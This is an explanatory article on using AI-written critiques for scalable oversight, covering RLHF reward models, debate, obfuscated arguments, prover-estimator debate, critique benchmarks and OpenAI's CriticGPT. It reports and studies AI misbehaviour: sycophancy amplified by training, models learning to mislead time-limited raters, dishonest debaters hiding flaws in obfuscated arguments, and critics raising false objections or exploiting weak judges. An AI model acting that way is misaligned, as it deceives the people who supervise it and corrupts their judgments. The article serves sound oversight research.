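# Using AI explanations of why an answer is wrong to check AI answers

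## What a critique is and why it needs checking

In research on supervising artificial intelligence (AI), a critique is a written explanation of what is wrong with an answer. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write critiques of summaries, computer programs and mathematical proofs, including those it wrote itself. A person who could not have found an error alone may still be able to check the place a critique identifies and decide whether the error is there. Using critiques this way is part of *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge on their own.

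### Ratings that miss errors

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on judgments of its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, and developers use a set of reward signals to rate them and then update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Some of those signals come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a sample of answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model then scores far more answers than people could read.

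In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that training on human feedback can conflate: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Training relies on the predicted approval, which reflects the weaknesses of the people whose judgments the reward model learned from. Some of their mistakes come from haste or inattention. Others would happen however careful they were, because, as Casper and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can misjudge a hard enough example even with perfect information and plenty of time.

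An overlooked error does not by itself teach a model to make errors. If raters gave the same marks to right answers and to subtly wrong ones, training would be indifferent between them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bad trait grows. Let g be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it lacks it, let r be the reward, and let β measure how hard training pushes toward reward. For a light push,

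change in the frequency of the trait ≈ β × Cov(g, r),

where the covariance is taken over the answers the model gave before this training. The trait becomes more common if answers that have it earn more, on average, than answers that lack it. Shapira and colleagues had sycophancy in mind, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the result holds for other traits too, including "contains an error that raters overlook". That trait will spread if, say, raters mark down a correct answer that admits a gap and mark up a fluent one that papers over it.

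A case of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The update used a new reward signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and judged that the clicks had probably contributed to the change, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

The evidence that models learn to mislead paid raters working under instructions is weaker than it first looked. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. In one version of the experiment, RLHF raised the share of wrong answers that people approved from 41.0% to 65.1%, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found that the code had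 cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in roughly 86 to 88% of examples. The reward model never saw the story. When they fixed both faults in another version of the experiment and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges. They do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how far ordinary training with paid raters turns that incentive into behaviour.

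### From a cleaning robot to a written objection

The name "scalable oversight" dates from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes an office cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. The robot could ask people whether they had lost anything, but not every time, so it would have to learn the right behaviour from few checks. The difficulty there was mostly the time and effort of checking. Later authors worry more about whether people can do the checking at all. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to determine, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has violated.

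Two proposals from 2018 used AI systems to help human judges. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested having two systems argue against each other before a person who picks the winner. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested training one system to help people evaluate the next. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tried a much simpler kind of help, a single written objection. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained language models to summarise some aspect of a text and to critique such summaries.

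One of their examples introduces most of the terms needed here. The text is a story whose narrator describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does whatever needs doing himself. The last words thank "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." Steve is the default player character in the video game Minecraft.

The *question* asked for a summary of the story's setting. The *answer* placed the story in a medieval kingdom and called the king good and active. The *verdict*, the bare judgment on whether the answer is right or wrong, was that it had a flaw. The *critique* read: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." A revised summary kept the medieval kingdom and placed it inside Minecraft, so the flaw was leaving out a fact that changes what kind of story this is.

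The *critic* is the model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique of the answer. The *checker* is the person who reads all three and judges both the critique and whether the answer is right. Saunders and colleagues told the people who wrote their training examples to keep each critique to a single issue and to avoid remarks like "This answer could be better", which give a checker nothing to look up.

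### Why checking can be easier than finding

To catch the omission unaided, a reader has to go through the whole story with the setting in mind and notice that its last two words change how the story should be understood. A checker who has read the critique can look for a video game, and one line is enough to confirm the critique if the checker has heard of Minecraft. Similarly, Saunders and colleagues note that confirming a software bug someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.

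Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku as an example of a task that takes a long time to do but that anyone can check quickly. A critique can make checking even quicker. If the critique is that the third row contains two sevens, the checker only has to look at that row.

A bare verdict does not have this advantage. Leike and colleagues based their proposal on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it, and they named yes-or-no questions as an exception. A "yes" is so short that judging it can mean working out the answer oneself. They added that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. "This summary is flawed" is a yes-or-no answer, so a checker who hears only that must read the story to find out whether it is true.

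Irving and colleagues put the hope in terms of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much work they take. Treat the checker as a procedure H that can do only a modest amount of work. Working alone, H can answer the easy questions, the class called P. If a powerful system supplies an answer x and H merely checks it, H can settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. Now let a second system raise an objection y. A good answer is one that survives every objection:

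there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question and 1 means that H still accepts the answer. The questions that fit this pattern form a class that includes NP and, as most computer scientists believe, goes beyond it. Saunders and colleagues read y as a critique: the system looks for an answer to which no critique exists that the checker would recognise as valid.

The analogy depends on H being right. In the mathematics, H is a fixed algorithm, and whatever it accepts counts as true. A person can be fooled, which makes "for every y" a very demanding condition, since one persuasive falsehood is enough to get a correct answer rejected. The ease of checking also varies by task. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, called "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle, but the critique paper he co-wrote that year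 lists tasks where the principle fails.

### The verification problem

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. A listener who knows nothing more will reject Bali. The second system then replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so Bali is possible after all. Until then, the listener can't tell from the wording of the objection that it is unsound. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply the missing fact, but a critique on its own comes with no opponent, so the checker has to supply it.

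The verification problem is that misleading critiques of good answers "may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor outputs", which Saunders and colleagues list among the limits of their work. When they asked their critic for a critique, it had to produce one even if the answer was perfect, and they relied on separate scores to estimate whether the answer had a flaw and whether the critique was any good. Debate has the same weakness, since misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out. The problem persists with better models, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still gives invented problems as the reason critiques remain imperfect aids.

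How much a checker learns from being persuaded depends on a ratio. By the ordinary rule for updating odds,

odds that the answer is wrong, after = odds before × (chance of being persuaded if it is wrong ÷ chance of being persuaded if it is right).

In an invented example, 20 of 100 answers are wrong. One critic persuades the checker to reject 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. Two thirds of the rejected answers are wrong, compared with one fifth of the original 100, so the critic has helped the checker pick out wrong answers. A more eloquent critic persuades the checker to reject nine in ten answers whether they are right or wrong, which comes to 18 wrong ones and 72 right ones. One fifth of these rejected answers are wrong, the same share as in the original 100, so this critic hasn't helped the checker tell wrong answers from right ones. Counting only the errors caught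 would favour the second critic, so any test of critics has to include correct answers as well.

Whether the answer is right and whether the alleged error exists are separate matters, and that gives four cases to keep apart.

| Case | The answer | What the critic writes | What happens if the checker goes along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid critique | Wrong | Names an error the answer contains | The checker rejects a wrong answer and knows why |
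| False objection to a right answer | Right | Alleges an error that is not there | The checker rejects a right answer |
| Right verdict for a wrong reason | Wrong | Alleges an error that is not there and leaves the real one out | The checker rejects a wrong answer and believes something false about it |
| Missed error | Wrong | Finds nothing to object to | The checker accepts a wrong answer |

The critique about the video game is valid. Suppose the critic had instead read the revised summary, which names Minecraft, and objected that "Minecraft Steve" is only the narrator's nickname for the king. This objection would be false, but a checker who had not read the story might well accept it, because it is specific and cites the text, as the valid critique does. In training, a correct summary would then receive a lower reward.

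When a critic reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, the error is harder to notice. Suppose the critic had objected to the original summary by saying that the king is not active at all, because the narrator never sees him give an order. The summary is flawed, so the verdict is right. But the narrator also reports that the king does whatever needs doing, so "active" is a fair description. Anyone who scores only the critic's verdicts will count this one as correct, and a writer who follows the advice will delete a true statement and still leave out the video game.

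A similar case appears among the randomly chosen samples that Saunders and colleagues printed. A summary of US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's views on human rights used the word "principals" where it needed "principles". Five critiques from the model all singled out that word. Three gave the right correction, one recommended adding an "l", and another recommended adding an "a". The human labeller marked only the three correct ones as helpful, which required only knowing how to spell. Two critiques could also object to the same line of a long proof, with only one of them identifying a real error, and it might take a mathematician to tell which.

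If the critic misses an error, the checker has no critique to examine. Had the critic raised no objection to the original summary, the checker would again have had to read the story without help, and might have read it less carefully than before, because the lack of an objection looks the same whether the answer is sound or the critic has missed a flaw.

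## Choosing tasks whose errors can be shown

A critique saves work only if checking it is easier than checking the whole answer. Saunders and colleagues made this their first criterion when designing artificial tasks to test critics. In one task, the model received a logical formula made of many three-variable clauses and had to set each variable to true or false so that every clause was true. A critique of a wrong answer names one false clause, so the checker only has to look up the values of the three variables in that clause.

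*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general test for tasks that nobody designed with critics in mind.

### Witnesses

The test depends on *witnesses*. A witness proves an error, and a checker can verify it by reading only a small part of the answer. It might be a counterexample to a claimed lemma, an input on which a program fails, or two lines of an answer that contradict each other. A domain is *witness-admitting* if wrong answers in it have witnesses. Matters of taste fail this test. So do claims that something exists when the answer doesn't say what it is, because no single example can refute them.

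The checker, whom Marro and colleagues call the verifier, has a limited budget B of time and effort. Given a question q, an answer a and a witness w, the verifier returns one of three results:

Check(w; q, a, B) = upheld, rejected or unresolved.

In their definition, a critique is a claim together with a witness, and it is valid if the verifier upholds the witness. The verifier must also be sound, meaning that it never upholds a bad witness. Otherwise, a "valid" critique would only be one that persuaded the verifier. The definition leaves the verification problem unsolved because it assumes a verifier that cannot be fooled about small things, though this is more plausible than assuming one that cannot be fooled about a fifty-page proof.

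Critics may make three kinds of claim. An *incorrectness* claim is that the answer contains a specific error. An *ill-posedness* claim is that the question is faulty, for example because it has two readings that lead to different answers. An *obscurity* claim is that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it within the budget. The witness for an obscurity claim is the gap itself, such as a major step with no justification. Without obscurity claims, a model could protect a wrong answer by being vague, because a critic can't point to an error in a missing step.

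### What surviving criticism proves

If the verifier is sound, one upheld witness proves that the answer is wrong, but finding no witness proves much less. Marro and colleagues call an answer *critique-resilient* if a particular set of critics, facing a particular verifier and budget, produces no valid claim that it is incorrect or obscure, though better critics might still produce one later.

Even in a domain where errors have witnesses, a critic may be unable to find one. Suppose an answer wrongly says that a very large number is prime. Any factor other than 1 and the number itself is a witness, and a checker can confirm it with one division, but finding such a factor may be too hard for every available critic.

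Formal proofs avoid this weakness because software checks every step. Marro and colleagues point out that the formal specification may be wrong, so a critic could still examine it.

### An experiment with eight models

Marro and colleagues tried the method on mathematics with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas, 352 in all, and answered it. A question counted only if the writing model's answer survived criticism from all the other models. The four strongest models wrote a question that counted in every area, while GPT-3.5, with up to five attempts at each, did so in eight.

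The other seven models then tried to answer each question, and the model that wrote the question either accepted or critiqued each answer. After a critique, the two models could debate for up to five turns each, and the remaining six models voted. People decided the case only if the vote was not unanimous.

People seldom had to settle a dispute. Of the 2,464 pairings of a question with an answering model, 1,897 involved a question that had passed the first test. The question writers objected to about 620 answers. The judges unanimously upheld 566 objections and rejected 10, which left 44 (1.8% of all pairings, or about 7% of the objections) for people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science. People also settled 17 disputes about the questions or the writers' own answers, so they made 61 decisions in the main run.

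One split vote concerned an answer about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The answer gave the formula for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm but called it the trace norm, which is a different measure of an operator's size. The critic pointed this out, and the answering model admitted the mistake. Five judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 voted against it, apparently because it mistook the admission for a successful defence. A person can settle this kind of dispute by looking up a definition.

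Under the rules, a critique also failed if the answer was flawed but the critic named an error that wasn't there. This kept critics from getting credit for a lucky verdict, but it also counted some flawed answers as winners. A critique succeeded if at least one substantial error it named was real, even if its other objections were false.

To rank the models, Marro and colleagues assumed that an answer's chance of surviving depends on the strength of the answering model, β, and the difficulty of the question, θ:

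chance of surviving = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β − θ)).

They estimated both from the results. Scores fitted to some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the others, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. The ranking also agreed fairly well with scores on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85.

The ranking hardly changed when a model replaced the people as final judge, even when that model was GPT-3.5. But people had decided so few of the cases that replacing them could not have changed it much. The result therefore gives little support to the conclusion Marro and colleagues draw from it, that a weak judge can supervise stronger models.

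A ranking can also be stable even when every critic misses some errors. To look for such errors, Marro and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question. It found 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) incompatible, meaning at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was 14 to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that two models share, so the true number of wrong surviving answers could be higher.

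### Questions that lead to more hard questions

Mathematics is a favourable case, but Saunders and colleagues give climate change as an unfavourable one. Suppose a critic objects that a climate plan would do more economic harm than good. To check this, a person has to answer a difficult economics question whose answer may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change, so the critique hasn't made the plan easier to evaluate.

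It may still be possible to show errors in parts of such a plan. For example, a critic can point out that a table of costs adds up wrongly, and anyone with a calculator can confirm it. But correcting the table may do little to show whether the plan would work.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

An argument can also contain an error that no critic can find, even when every step looks checkable. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued for right and wrong answers to physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not find. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

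They illustrate it with a very large number whose factors nobody can find. A fast test shows that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but could say which only by finding a factor. If the debate moves to either claim, the dishonest debater splits that claim in two again.

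Barnes and Christiano consider this example artificial because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard. They found a similar strategy that worked for all the physics questions they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, argues for it, and then does the same for each new claim. In their formal logic version, every round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. Ten rounds would produce 1,024 claims, so a checker who picked one at random would almost always pick a true one.

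If an honest critic cannot locate the mistake in a long, obfuscated argument, it can say only that there is one somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Accepting such critiques can therefore lead the checker to reject any long, correct answer, but requiring critics to identify the specific mistake means the checker will accept the obfuscated argument.

The only evidence of how common this is comes from a few worked examples, and according to the discussion under the post, Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that debate can be trusted when an argument is either small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws.

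### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by having the critic estimate probabilities instead of finding the flaw. One model, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim, says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks that subclaim into smaller ones. The two models repeat these steps until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

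In the last round the prover's reward is

d × (j − p),

where p is the estimator's probability and j is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The direction d is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds work in a similar way, except that they compare the estimator's new probabilities with its previous ones.

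Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one at random and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can consistently judge the conclusion false without locating the flaw, because it assigns probability 1 to there being a false subclaim among the ten.

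A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against ten true subclaims. It would be off by only 0.1 on each but completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, and it grows with the length of the chain.

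An example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 probability of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

They also assume that an honest prover can answer every subquestion in its own argument. Under both assumptions, an honest prover can win. If either fails, a dishonest prover still gains nothing on average from obfuscation, but a correct answer may lose because its only available argument is too delicate. Mathematical proofs are well suited to witnesses, but they tend to be delicate in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use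 their protocol for less exact ones.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists, with computing needs not too far above the prover's. Its construction uses the true answers, so nobody could run it as a training method, and the estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem by using a new definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical study of that condition. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, called for trials with human participants because nobody had yet tested the protocol empirically.

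### Arguments without witnesses

In philosophy and similar fields, critics often can't offer easily checked evidence that an answer is wrong. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study questions with no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, but where arguments still help. They start from the idea that people can agree on how good an objection is while disagreeing about the conclusion. For example, philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but both sides recognise some objections to it as important.

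The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Where other benchmarks record the location of a known error, this one records how experts rated each objection. The main ratings run from 0 to 1:

- *Centrality* is how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength* is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
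- *Correctness* is the proportion of the critique that is true.

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how far the critique refutes the position. Correctness is separate, because a critique may be entirely true without weakening the position, or may contain a decisive objection and a mistaken example.

One position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all her beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is poor because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts rated its strength at 0, 0 and 0.1, but the model Claude Opus 4 gave it an overall score of 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise contains a hidden "ought": if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she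 thinks they ought to do. All three experts rated its strength at 1. Both critiques have the same conclusion, that the derivation fails, and differ only in their reasons.

Agreement among experts matters more here than in mathematics, because their ratings take the place of a known answer. Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and Oesterheld rated 209 of them. On a combined scale, the two differed by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5 differed from Cooper by 0.208. In a separate test on 52 critiques, up to six raters compared their scores and discussed them for seven or eight hours. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three remained. In one, the raters had different intuitions about whether a person born without legs is as unfree to walk as a person whose government removed their legs. These results suggest that experts can rate arguments fairly consistently, though the group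 was small and reached much of its agreement through discussion.

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers used the ratings to fine-tune Qwen 3.6-27B as a judge that reads a critique and gives it a digit from 0 to 9. They then tested it on critiques it had not seen. They measured error by how often the judge put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the expert rated far apart. Training closed about half the gap between the original model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In one of the five test splits the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and longer training brought it down to 0.053.

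Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had given 58 model-written critiques a score of 0.1 or less. The original model rated 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques by people. The trained judge rated none of either group that high. The original model may have overrated more of the model-written critiques because it mistook fluent, confident writing for good reasoning, or because Cooper and colleagues had deliberately included some that other AI judges overrated.

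The judge might have learned only to distrust the style of a language model, which would work well on this dataset because its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak. The researchers tested this by having the critiques reworded, and the improvement persisted. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on exact wording, though it could still depend on other superficial features that survive a rewrite. The researchers have not yet trained a model to write critiques that this judge rates highly, and they expect that such a model would find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses without reasoning any better.

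## Building a critic with planted errors and human ratings

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to predict critiques that people had written. OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, learned from people's ratings of its critiques, and most of the programs it trained on contained bugs that people had planted. Later developers have replaced much of this human work with other models and known answers.

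### One model for every task

Saunders and colleagues trained the 2022 model to do every task the method needed, so that the critic would have learned whatever the answering model had learned and could in principle recognise the same mistakes. The model could write an answer to a question. When given a question and an answer, it could judge whether the answer had a flaw, describe a flaw or write a better answer. When also given a critique, it could judge whether the critique was valid and helpful, or revise the answer to address it.

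Most of the tasks start from a model's output, so data collection took three rounds. In the first, labellers wrote questions about more than 2,000 passages and answered the questions. A model trained on those answers then produced new ones, which labellers rated out of 7, criticised and often revised. Labellers had to write at least one critique of any answer they rated below 7, and an answer without critiques counted as flawless. In the last round, the model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and labellers marked the helpful ones. For topic-based summaries, the main task, the training set contained about 6,200 human answers, 15,300 critiques and 41,700 judgments of critiques.

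The critic objected even to perfect answers because, in the training text, every critique followed the word "Yes", given in reply to the question of whether the answer had any flaws. To pick out the better critiques, Saunders and colleagues turned the model's probabilities for its two possible replies on the helpfulness task into a score,

helpfulness score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)),

and could then sample several critiques and keep the one with the highest score. Revisions based on critiques chosen this way tended to be better than revisions made without a critique. Revisions based on unselected critiques were not. Sampling several revisions without critiques and keeping the best may have worked better still.

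Labellers found the model's critiques helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, a general-purpose OpenAI model of the time, but less often than critiques by people. Training a critic to imitate human critiques also limits what it can find. Saunders and colleagues thought their model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written.

### Planting a bug

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built CriticGPT from GPT-4, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time. CriticGPT reads a programming question and an answer, usually a short Python program, then quotes passages from the answer and comments on each.

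One task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path started with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the check and wrote that a directory with a similar name would get past it. The objection is valid, and anyone can confirm this by trying a path such as "/safedir2/notes". In the same critique, CriticGPT also listed as a problem that the program opened files only for reading, although the task did not require writing to them. McAleese and colleagues call a trivial complaint like this a *nitpick*, and they ask raters about nitpicks separately from false objections, which they call hallucinated bugs.

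To produce training data, OpenAI paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written. One program made n separate empty lists. In the altered version, the expression `[[]] * n` made n references to a single list, so a change to one entry would appear in all of them. Contractors then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered program three times and tried to make sure it missed the bug at least once. OpenAI updated that critic twice over the months of data collection, so later bugs had to get past better critics.

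The contractor next compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a false objection?
- Was it concise?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

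OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Whether an objection was true therefore affected the reward only through the contractors' overall rankings, which also reflected completeness, length and style.

### Why a known bug improves the ratings

If contractors had rated critiques of unaltered programs instead, they might have preferred whichever critique was better written, and might have been unable to check an obscure claim. They could not have marked a critique down for missing a bug that they had missed themselves. Many of the programs would have had no serious bug.

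Because a planted bug is known in advance, contractors can check whether a critique mentions it. They agreed with each other more on this question than on the others. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 replaced the human raters in that comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model.

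This safeguard covers only the planted bug. If a critique names that bug and three other problems, the contractor has to check the other three without a reference. A false objection among them can still get a good rating if the contractor believes it.

A critic might also learn to recognise tampering instead of bugs, for instance by spotting a line whose style doesn't match the rest. To check for obvious signs of tampering, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered programs from good ones. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did better. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so they were not relying only on the cues the classifier used.

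### Choosing between short and long critiques

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues describe this tradeoff in terms of *precision*, the share of alleged errors that are real, and *recall*, the share of real errors that the critic finds. They controlled the tradeoff with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search.

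The procedure makes the critic start by quoting a passage and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes each quote another passage and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. The procedure picks the one with the highest total of

reward score + w × number of quoted passages,

where w is a weight that the developers choose.

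Suppose critique A has a reward score of 1.2 and quotes two passages, while critique B has a score of 0.8 and quotes five. With a weight of 0.1 per quoted passage, A wins by 1.4 to 1.3. With a weight of 0.2, B wins by 1.8 to 1.6. The choice switches at a weight of about 0.13, where B's three extra passages make up for its lower reward score.

The larger weight has helped the checker if one of the extra passages contains a bug that A missed, but if all three comments are false, it has only added three objections to refute. The bonus is the same in both cases because it depends only on the number of passages with comments. Only the reward score can penalise false comments, and only as well as it learned to from the contractors.

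McAleese and colleagues tried four weights, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. Higher weights made critiques more complete but added spurious claims. They used the setting that averaged four for most of their results. They did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing this would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each one.

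### What CriticGPT found

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs planted in programs than human contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique, and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to their shorter reviews, and after that to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. The researchers expected that some people could outperform the models.

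The preference was weaker for natural bugs, meaning mistakes by ChatGPT that an earlier rater had already caught.

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

A rate of 50% would mean no preference. As *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out, these figures compare critiques with one another. They don't give the proportion of CriticGPT's objections that were true.

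CriticGPT raised fewer false objections and nitpicks than ChatGPT but far more than people did, and McAleese and colleagues called the rate "still quite high". Without the search procedure, CriticGPT was more precise than ChatGPT on natural bugs but less complete. But ChatGPT had received much more training, and CriticGPT did better on both measures than a version of ChatGPT trained a similar amount.

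People working with CriticGPT started from its comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's but contained fewer false objections, so people contributed mainly by removing bad objections. Compared with critiques by unaided contractors, they were more complete but contained more false objections. CriticGPT alone did not match this combination of completeness and precision at any setting of the search weight.

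Overall, though, raters did not like the teams' critiques any better than CriticGPT's. They preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the two figures. People also failed to filter out every false objection, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that they sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing one.

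McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference suggests that CriticGPT found real errors outside programming. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the reviewers had read its critiques, so some of the difference could be due to the critiques persuading them.

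Only one experiment measured whether critics helped people reach correct verdicts. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem passed the tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect the reason is that they sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique for each solution. They also never trained a model on ratings made with a critic's help, so they did not show that such ratings lead to better code.

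### How planted bugs differ from real ones

The bugs OpenAI planted were more severe than the natural bugs in its test and harder for people to catch. But a person had already caught those natural bugs, which makes them an unusually easy sample. We can't tell from this comparison how planted bugs differ from natural bugs that nobody has noticed.

How closely planted errors match real ones matters because a critic learns which kinds of error to look for. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT tended to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its training also included few errors spread over many lines, since contractors mostly planted bugs they could describe in one place.

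Bugs made by a mechanical rule can be too easy to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of code that describes computer hardware. For each of 42 designs, the models reviewed a correct version, a version with a real bug written by a language model, and a version with a planted change such as a swapped operator. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. A swapped operator changes one visible symbol, whereas a real bug is part of code that a model generated to look right. The models also rejected the correct version about 22% of the time. These false alarms are a much larger problem than the missed bugs, and planting better bugs would not reveal them.

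*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a much larger difference in general code review. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, fell from 0.847 to 0.066 on samples that contained only real bugs. The planted changes were small, familiar and unambiguous, with a median length of five lines. Missing information may explain part of the drop, because the reviewers saw only the proposed change, and some real problems depend on how the rest of the system uses it.

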